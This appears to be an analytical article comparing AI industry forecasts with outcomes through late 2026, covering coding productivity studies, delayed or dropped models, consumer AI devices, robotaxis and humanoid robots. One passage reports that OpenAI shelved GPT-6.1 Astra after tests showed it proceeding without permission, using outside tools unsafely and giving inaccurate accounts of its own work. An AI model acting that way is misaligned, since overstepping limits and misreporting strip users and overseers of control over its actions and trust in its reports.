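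Zuckerberg's other forecast was more ambitious. Fore reports that in January 2025 he said an AI agent would that year have the coding and problem-solving skills of "around a good mid-level engineer". Anthropic has Claude judge whether its own coding sessions succeeded without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. A mid-level engineer who needed correction on three out of four such tasks would probably not keep the job, though many mid-level jobs consist of better-defined work. The forecast looks somewhat too aggressive, perhaps by half a year.

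### Why share of code is not output

If programmers type as much code as before and AI adds the rest, a 90% AI share means the total amount of code has grown tenfold. If the total stays the same, a 90% share means programmers type a tenth of what they used to and have time for other things. The share doesn't distinguish between these cases or show whether the extra code or free time is worth much. It also leaves out uses of AI that produce few new lines. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and to understand existing code.

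At the October 2025 event, Amodei linked the share of code written by AI to engineers' output. The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code* quotes him as saying that engineers can concentrate on the hardest 10% and "end up being 10 times more productive". A study of a company that reached 90% allows a direct comparison with this claim.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, 2.09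 times the 21.2 a month in early 2025.

Some of the doubling may have had other causes. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record, and removed company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though those methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, unlike in randomized trials of developer speed. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

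The extra pull requests seem to be real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and a larger proportion of the changes were new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, but that coarse check can miss defects that surface later.

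Redwood guessed that even if AI truly wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. A reader of its analysis replied that merged code has to pass review, and that he would be surprised if productivity rose less than fourfold. The gain at this company was between 1.46 and 2.09 times, much closer to Redwood's guess, although review was also getting lighter. The gain may have been larger at Anthropic, where the median of 130 research staff estimated in March 2026 that they produced about four times as much with AI, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

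Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens to the extra code further along. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread as far. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, developers produced:

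- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits (the 180% increase that press reports quote)
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.5 times as many projects touched
- 1.3 times as many releases, meaning packaged versions for people to use

If those developers wrote as much code by hand as before, AI would account for about 94% of their lines, since 1 divided by 17.3 is about 6%. Amodei's 90% forecast would then have come true for them, while releases rose by 30%.

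Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. People still have to review changes, test them and decide what to ship, and more code can't replace that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where a value below 1 means the two are more complements than substitutes. In a simplified one-step version, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is code, H is human effort and both start at 1. If human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code raises output only from 1 to about 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but any positive weights would also give a ceiling.

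Similarly, the number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has increased since mid-2025, sharply in two of the three, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users need time to find them. They also don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which is where much of the benefit may be.

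Amodei made a stronger forecast at Davos in January 2026, predicting that AI might handle most or all software engineering work from start to finish within six to twelve months, Nolan reports. A few weeks later he gave Patel an estimate of "one or two years" for end-to-end coding. The Davos forecast runs until late January 2027. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that human review of code had become a bottleneck in its own work. By January it might still be possible to argue that AI handles most software engineering work, but the prospect of it handling all of that work by then looks too aggressive.

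## Models and products that came late, fell short or never shipped

Companies largely control when their own products ship, so their forecasts of release dates should be more accurate than their chief executives' forecasts of superhuman AI. Release dates are also easier to check, because customers either had the product by then or didn't. It is harder to decide whether the product that shipped is the one the company described, because companies rename models, merge them and release only part of what they demonstrated.

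### GPT-5

In March 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. She expected PhD-level intelligence on specific tasks in about a year and a half, around the end of 2025.

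The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see the new model, code-named Orion, around the middle of that year. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for it, and the results disappointed its researchers each time. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing.

On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 would combine the GPT line with OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When a user asked about timing, he replied "weeks" for GPT-4.5 and "months" for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later. In April he said that combining everything was harder than OpenAI had thought, and that the company would first release the reasoning model o3 on its own. OpenAI released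 GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

GPT-5 was on time by the February statement, since six months is a fair reading of "months", but about 13 months late by Microsoft's reported expectation. The model released as GPT-5 was also a different product from the one Microsoft expected. OpenAI seems to have released its first attempt at GPT-5 under a lower version number, so anyone who checks only the name will overlook that miss.

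Altman did a lot to raise expectations in the weeks before the launch. He said on a podcast in July that GPT-5 had answered a question he couldn't and made him feel useless. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. At the launch he made the claim about PhD-level ability that Marcus was still criticizing a year later.

GPT-5 was received poorly, and Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some bars in OpenAI's presentation charts did not match the numbers printed on them. The component that decides whether a question needs a quick answer or a long one broke down on the first day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, an older model whose warm tone many people liked, then restored paying users' access within days of their protests.

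The first two of Marcus's adjectives seem fair. The third can be checked against measurements, starting with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch gives each model a capability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, choosing the values for which a logistic curve in a × (C − D) best fits the models' actual scores. A moderate score on a hard benchmark therefore raises a model's capability number much more than a high score on an easy one. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

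On this index, o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of 2.9 points in a little under four months. That was slightly below trend, because the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, which is four or five points over the same period.

GPT-4 scores about 126, roughly 24 points below GPT-5, but o3 had already gained 21 of those points. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, GPT-5 would have looked like a much bigger jump. In August 2025, Epoch judged that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major leaps over their predecessors on benchmarks. Altman's forecast that the gap would equal the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore looks about right, though it can't be checked exactly because the tests that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 were too easy to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.

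METR's measurements also show no stall. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. That growth corresponds to a doubling time of roughly six months, slightly shorter than the seven months METR had found for the years since 2019.

Most users had never compared GPT-5 with o3. Altman said that fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before the launch, and that 7% did a few days after it. Most users got a much stronger model, although some mainly noticed that it was less friendly. "Disappointing" is a reasonable description of GPT-5 compared with the Death Star and PhD talk, and a defensible one compared with o3. The poor reception did not show that AI progress had stopped, and Epoch's index kept rising afterwards.

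### Models held up by weak results

Meta never released Behemoth, its largest model of 2025. In April of that year, it released two smaller models in its Llama 4 family and previewed Behemoth as a third, with nearly two trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Meta said that Behemoth, still in training, already beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks. It had also used Behemoth to help train the two smaller models.

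In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had moved its internal target for releasing the model from April to June, and then to the autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. Meta had given no public date, so it missed no public deadline. But it had previewed the model and published its scores, which leads people to expect a release within months, and it never released the model.

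Google previewed Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and said that the model would launch in June. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), the model was weak at programming, and Google restarted training because adding more programming examples to the training data in late June had not improved it enough. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4% on 16 July.

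On 30 September Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson said the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. By Google's own figures, Argon beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks and trailed them on others, including two of the four coding tests (The Business Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

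Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, so a forecast that it would ship by June was wrong. A forecast that Google would have a new top model by June was about three and a half months too aggressive, and that model, Argon, is probably better than the one Google originally planned. Listing Gemini 3.5 Pro only as "never shipped" makes a fifteen-week delay sound much worse than it was.

### Grok 5

Musk has given more release dates for Grok 5 than any other company head has for a single model. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) reproduces his post of 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, saying that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year and would be "crushingly good". He later put the chance that it would achieve AGI, by which he meant the ability to do anything a person with a computer can do, at "10% and rising".

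At an investor conference in November 2025 he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026 and said Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure. Grok 5 did not come out that quarter either. In June 2026, when SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, was listing its shares, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew when Grok 5 would arrive. Grok 4 was by then almost a year old and ranked behind models from more than ten competitors.

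The company did ship other models. Musk said in June that it would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had followed by late September, but the promised monthly series of from-scratch models had not. Three models in about three months is close to the pace he promised.

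On 24 September Musk wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic" about having a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 in "2 to 3 months", or by 24 December at the latest. On 10 November he conceded that the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 as comparable to Fable 5.1 on most work. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, so Musk would need an even later model within weeks to meet the December deadline, and he will very probably miss it.

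In the same exchange, Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in "2 or 3 months", which meant between 10 January and 10 February 2027. Seven weeks after his September post, he still put the goal two to three months away.

The forecast for Grok 5 also became more modest. In November 2025 the forecast was that it would be the best on every measure, but a year later Musk predicted only that it would beat Opus 5.5. Grok 5 could do that and still not lead, because the day before Musk's post Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it reported were stronger than Opus 5.5 on nearly everything it tested. The newer forecast is easier to check, though, because Opus 5.5 will not change.

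Musk has not explained the delay to Grok 5, but he has explained some smaller ones. xAI wrote new software for training and running Grok 4.8, "which took some extra time", as The News' *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* (2026) quotes him. It also had to clean up much of the data that teaches the model to follow instructions. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives a likely cause for the delay to Grok 4.7. In the last stage of training, xAI had apparently penalised long answers too heavily, and the model gave up early on hard tasks and didn't check its work properly.

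### Too few chips, and failed safety tests

Some models work well enough, but their developers lack the computing power to finish them or offer them to everyone. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, first to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Altman said this was because the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run such models. Subscribers on cheaper plans got it the following week.

The Chinese company DeepSeek missed a planned May 2025 launch of its next reasoning model, R2. The Financial Times reported that August that the main reason was persistent technical problems in training the model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. A shortage of chips may also have contributed to the delay of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists a shortage of computing power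 among the causes, along with bureaucracy and departing staff. However, this account is second-hand, and weak coding results are enough to explain the delay.

Safety tests have delayed models, sometimes by weeks and sometimes indefinitely. In July 2025 OpenAI was days from releasing a model that anyone could download. Altman postponed it for more safety tests, saying that a company can't withdraw such a model after release. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks late.

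The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved at the end of September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI plans to keep working on the underlying model, so a later version may reach the public.

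Behemoth wasn't capable enough, but GPT-6.1 Astra apparently was on most tests of skill. A forecast that OpenAI would be selling it by October was therefore wrong, even though OpenAI could build it by then.

The distinction isn't perfectly clear. OpenAI had been trying to fix what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a hard task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within bounds. Apart from any danger, a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse tool, so this could also be called a weak result.

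### Siri, the AI Pin, the R1 and Recall

Consumer products have to work for people who don't care how they work, and several of the best-known failures came from there.

**Siri.** In June 2024 Apple announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages, emails and calendar, understand what was on the screen and carry out actions inside apps. Apple said that features not released that autumn would come "over the course of the next year", that is, by June 2025. It used the new Siri features to advertise the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it postponed the personalised Siri and withdrew an advertisement that showed it.

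Bloomberg reported that the head of the Siri team had told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. That is good enough for a demonstration, where the presenter picks the examples, but an assistant that gets a flight time wrong one time in four is worse than no assistant. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, later said that the first design couldn't reach the quality customers expected and that Apple had moved to a second one.

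The new Siri came out with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, about 15 months after the deadline and 27 months after the announcement. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* reports that Apple developed the models behind it with Google, using Gemini technology. Apple calls it a beta. Users have to switch it on, and some have to join a waiting list. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* adds that at launch it worked only in English, needed an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and was not available in China or on iPhones in the European Union.

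The new Siri seems to do what Apple described in 2024. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, tried a test version for a month and found that it did all the main things he had wanted. He writes for a site devoted to Apple products, and one reviewer can't measure reliability across millions of phones. Still, the feature exists, and the forecast was wrong about the date.

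**The Humane AI Pin.** In November 2023 Humane, a company founded by two former Apple employees, announced a $699 device that clips onto clothing, takes spoken questions and projects text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as a way to spend less time with a phone. The company said the pin would ship in March 2024, but the first ones shipped on 11 April.

Reviewers found that Humane's AI Pin was slow, ran hot and often gave wrong answers. Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer with millions of viewers, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. The New York Times reported that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year and had about 10,000 orders by early April 2024. The Verge later found that customers were returning pins faster than Humane was selling them. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million, less than its investors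 had put in, and it switched off the service at the end of that month.

The start-up Rabbit unveiled the **Rabbit R1**, a $199 pocket device, in January 2024. Rabbit said that its "large action model" had learned to operate apps as a person does, so the owner could ask it to book a trip. It also said that owners would be able to teach it new tasks. Buyers expected the first units around the end of March, but the devices arrived in late April.

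At launch, the R1 could operate four outside services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Journalists at Android Authority showed that its software could run as an app on an ordinary phone, so it was unclear why anyone needed the device. Owners got a test version of the teaching feature in November 2024. Rabbit had promised an agent that could use arbitrary websites, which nobody had at that point. Even OpenAI, with far more money and staff, was still months away from one.

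Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's R1 each shipped only a few weeks late, but both companies overestimated how well the devices would work, and Humane also overestimated how many people would buy one.

**Recall**, a Windows feature, saves an image of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for new laptops due on 18 June. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, then showed that Recall kept the text it extracted from the images in an unencrypted database, where malicious software could copy months of someone's activity.

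Microsoft pulled Recall five days before its planned launch. The company then encrypted the data, made the feature optional and required users to prove their identity before searching. Testers got the new version in November 2024, and Microsoft began the general release on 25 April 2025, ten months late. The AI worked from the beginning, but Microsoft had neglected ordinary security engineering, and forecasts based on benchmark scores don't account for that kind of obstacle.

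### Counting the products that came on time

A list of failures can't show how often companies miss their dates, because it leaves out the dates they met. That would take a record of every dated promise, and the kept ones are easy to forget. Several products arrived on or near their promised dates. Altman said on 4 April 2025 that o3 would come in a couple of weeks, and it came 12 days later. Musk said in late July 2026 that Grok 4.6 would launch around 7 August (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*), and it launched on the 12th. Grok 4.7 was due on 12 September and appeared in the week of the 21st. Apple announced writing tools and notification summaries at the same June 2024 event as the new Siri, and released them on 28 October, in the autumn as promised.

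The kept promises are not directly comparable with the misses. Nearly all of them were made a few weeks ahead, when the product was almost finished and its release was easy to predict, while the broken promises about Siri and Grok 5 were made several months or a year ahead. Comparing promises made equally far in advance would be fairer, and would probably still show that the long-range ones usually slip.

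Some companies also avoid missing release dates by not announcing them in advance. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on the day it released it in September 2024. Any collection of dated promises therefore overrepresents the executives who talk the most, such as Musk.

Delays at one company are also weak evidence about the field as a whole. If four companies each have an independent 40% chance of releasing a new leading model within six months, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A forecast about "the best model available" can therefore be correct even if most of the companies are late. The true figure is somewhat lower because the chances aren't independent: a chip shortage, for example, would affect all four. Still, Behemoth's disappearance did not noticeably slow any company except Meta.

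Each delay in the table runs from the end of the promised period. "Internal" marks a target that journalists reported but the company had not announced.

| Model or product | Date given | What happened | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | March 2024 | Shipped 11 April 2024 | Under 1 |
| Rabbit R1 | End of March 2024 | Shipped late April 2024 | About 1 |
| Recall | 18 June 2024 | General release from 25 April 2025 | 10 |
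| GPT-5, Microsoft's expectation | Mid-2024 (internal) | Released 7 August 2025 | About 13 |
| GPT-5, Altman's statement | "Months" from February 2025 | Released 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Apple's writing tools and summaries | Autumn 2024 | Released 28 October 2024 | 0 |
| Personalised Siri | By June 2025 | Beta from 14 September 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 | "Weeks" from 12 February 2025 | Released 27 February 2025 | 0 |
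| o3 | "A couple of weeks" from 4 April 2025 | Released 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (internal) | Never released | No end date |
| OpenAI's downloadable model | Mid-July 2025 | Released 5 August 2025 | Under 1 |
| Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | More than 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | Dropped; Gemini 4 Argon opened to all on 13 October 2026 | 3.5, to the replacement |
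| Grok 4.6 | About 7 August 2026 | Released 12 August 2026 | Under 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 | Released in the week of 21 September 2026 | Under 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 (internal) | Shelved in September 2026 | No end date |

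## Targets for robotaxis and humanoid robots

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, and a humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person and meant for jobs that people do now. Their makers have given unusually concrete forecasts, with a number of machines and a date, and anyone can check many of them against company filings and government registers. Whether a robotaxi forecast came true depends heavily on what counts as a driverless car. Driving is unsupervised only if no human in or near the car is responsible for stepping in, and some of the miles that companies and reporters have called "unsupervised" don't meet that definition.

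### Tesla's robotaxi dates

On 29 January 2025, Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would launch "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving in Austin in June". He was confident that Tesla would also release it in California that year, and thought it would probably reach many other parts of the United States by December. According to the transcript in Steiner (2025), *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*, he admitted that people saw him as the boy who cried wolf, but insisted that "there's a damn wolf this time". In 2019, he had forecast that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road within about a year.

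On 22 April 2025 he went further and predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year", a deadline of 31 December 2026. Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) also records his argument that Tesla's software would work in every American city once it worked in a few, because it relies on cameras and a general AI system instead of detailed maps of each neighbourhood. He said most Teslas already on the road could become robotaxis.

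The weak step in this argument is the word "worked". Software that handles 99% of trips without trouble is a good driver's assistant in every city, but it isn't reliable enough to run as a driverless taxi anywhere.

In July 2025 Musk said Tesla's driverless taxis would probably be available to half of all Americans by December if regulators agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025). By October the year-end goal was 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, with no safety drivers in parts of Austin, which Longport noted was much narrower. In January 2026 Tesla named seven more metropolitan areas it would reach by the end of June.

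| Target | When stated | Position at the deadline | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one in the car in Austin by June 2025 | January 2025 | 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee on board | Unsupervised since January 2026 |
| Unsupervised driving in California by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | None | None; a safety driver still rides along |
| Half the US population by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area | Parts of areas that hold about a tenth of the population |
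| 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | Two | Eight, one of them supervised |
| Seven named new areas by the end of June 2026 | January 2026 | Two | Five |
| Cybercab production from the second quarter of 2026 | October 2025 | Started that quarter | 822 Cybercabs on the Texas register |
| Millions of autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026 | April 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | 1,556 vehicles on the Texas register |

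Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with a fleet of the size Musk had planned, 10 to 20 cars on "day one" (Mathews, 2025). But an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor and could stop the car. Fortune (2025) reported that within weeks a monitor had to stop a car from running a railroad crossing as a train approached.

Tesla's robotaxi service had about 200 cars in early 2026, 158 in the Bay Area and 42 in Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint*. In the Bay Area, a human monitor sat in the driver's seat. Tesla first offered public rides without a monitor in Austin on 22 January 2026, about seven months after its June 2025 target, and at first used only a few cars for them.

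These numbers are easy to misread because the meaning of "unsupervised" changed over time. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) lists a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin by October 2025, when a monitor was still riding in the public cars. In July 2026, thirteen months after the launch, Tesla gave a total of 2.5 million paid miles, of which 380,000 (15%) were without a monitor.

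*Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that an analyst on the July 2026 earnings call asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Reuters had tried the service in Dallas and Houston and found long waits and, at times, no cars. According to the same report, Tesla had reached three of the seven promised areas before 21 July. The number at the end of June was two, because Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) dates the Miami launch to July. Phoenix and Las Vegas were still being prepared.

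Tesla expanded much faster in the autumn. By 12 November it offered rides around the clock in Austin, San Antonio, Houston, Fort Worth, Dallas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Those cities and their suburbs hold around 34 million people, about 10% of Americans. Tesla serves only part of each area, so the share of people who can order a ride is lower. Eleven months after the deadline, its coverage was still at most a fifth of the forecast, which was half the population.

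The forecast of millions of autonomous Teslas was the least accurate. By 25 November, Texas's register of vehicles that companies may run without a driver listed 1,556 for Tesla, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026). Even one million would be more than 600 times that number. A 2025 forecast of hundreds of thousands of robotaxis on American roads by the end of 2026 (Value The Markets' *Tesla profit plunges in latest quarter*) was also more than a hundred times too high.

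Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), does not fulfil Musk's forecasts of autonomous cars, although 1.48 million customers had subscribed to it by mid-2026. Their cars steer, brake and change lanes by themselves, but Tesla says in a footnote on the system, "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous".

The trend since May is more favourable to him. Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register in late May, 739 on 9 October and 1,556 on 25 November, so the number has recently doubled about every six weeks. At that rate, Tesla would reach a million around the start of 2028, and the forecast would be about a year early rather than absurd. There's little reason to expect nine more doublings at that pace, since each one needs more depots, cities and riders. Still, Tesla runs cars without anyone on board, which is evidence against critics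 who thought a camera-based system could never do that.

### The Cybercab

The Cybercab is a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Tesla planned to start volume production in 2026 and build millions of the cars. In October 2025 Musk said production would start in the second quarter of 2026, and it did. Public rides began in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla has announced that they will start in Miami on 12 December.

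However, in July Tesla stopped forecasting volume production for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Tesla переносит массовое производство Cybercab, Semi и Megapack* (2026). A company can meet a production start date by building a handful of vehicles, so meeting it is weak evidence of volume. Tesla's Texas factory has equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but Tesla warns investors that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

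Two smaller Tesla targets are due in December 2026. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription, and aims to start deliveries that month (Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026)). Musk also said in January 2025 that owners would probably be able to add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026, and in late 2026 he said this could start within a month.

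### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has made fewer bold promises in recent years and has grown steadily. The weekly figures below are the company's own up to February 2026, and the last is from California's regulator.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Service |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10,000 | Phoenix and San Francisco |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Los Angeles added |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | About 700 vehicles |
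| April 2025 | 250,000 | About 1,500 vehicles; Austin added |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | About 3,000 vehicles |
| September 2026 | 357,000 in California alone | 13 or 14 cities across the country |

The two city counts in the last row come from different sources. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives 14 cities after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

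Waymo set one ambitious target for 2026, a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. Herger's headline figure of four million trips a month, given with a question mark, would be about 920,000 a week. If that is right, Waymo will come close to its target, but it does not publish exact fleet sizes and nobody outside the company can confirm the total yet.

Waymo seems to have learned caution after it, too, forecast far more than it could deliver. In March 2018 it said that up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, built over two years, could make a million trips a day. In September 2026 it made about 51,000 trips a day in California. Its record looks better now mainly because it changed its forecasts.

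In August 2023, California's regulator allowed Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. GM still expected $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

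The industry did meet some modest targets. The Chinese company Pony.ai said it would have 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025 and passed that number. When it set the goal, it already had several hundred cars and had agreed with carmakers on the rest, so the target depended more on a few months of factory output than on a breakthrough in software.

### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot company may have built many machines, shipped fewer, and have hardly any doing paid work without a remote operator. Headlines tend to use the largest of these numbers.

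**Tesla's Optimus** had the most aggressive targets. In April 2024 Musk said Tesla might sell the robot to other companies by the end of 2025. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 that year. He doubted Tesla would make exactly that many, but he expected several thousand and was "confident they will do useful things" by December. In April 2025 he expected thousands to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year.

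A year later, on a January 2026 call, Musk spoke of several hundred units, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). He also said that the robots were not doing material work in Tesla's factories and were there mostly to learn. If he expected about 3,000 robots, his forecast was perhaps five to ten times too high. His forecast that they would do useful work was also wrong.

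Musk had once mentioned 50,000 robots for 2026. By October 2025 he was promising only that a production line would start before the end of 2026, and Tesla met that target. On 21 October 2026 it announced its first production-quality robots, from a line in Fremont, California, with a design capacity of a million a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot.

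Supply-chain reports in September mentioned a goal of 1,000 robots a week by the end of that month. Tesla almost certainly missed it, since the company was still describing an early production ramp three weeks later. Musk now expects deliveries outside Tesla around the end of 2027, so the date for outside sales has moved back two years in the two and a half years since April 2024.

**Figure**, a Californian start-up, said in early 2025 that it could ship 100,000 robots over four years, a forecast that stays open until 2029. Its best evidence of real work comes from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where its robots loaded metal parts for a welding station. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had run for about 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The robots did paid, repetitive factory work, but for fewer hours than one full-time employee works in a year.

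In March 2025, **1X** planned to test its home robot in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. In October 2025 it opened orders for the robot, NEO, at $20,000, with deliveries from 2026, so the 2025 target was too aggressive. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that month, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. 1X was open about this. Buyers could book a remote operator for chores the robot had not learned, and the company would use the recordings to train it.

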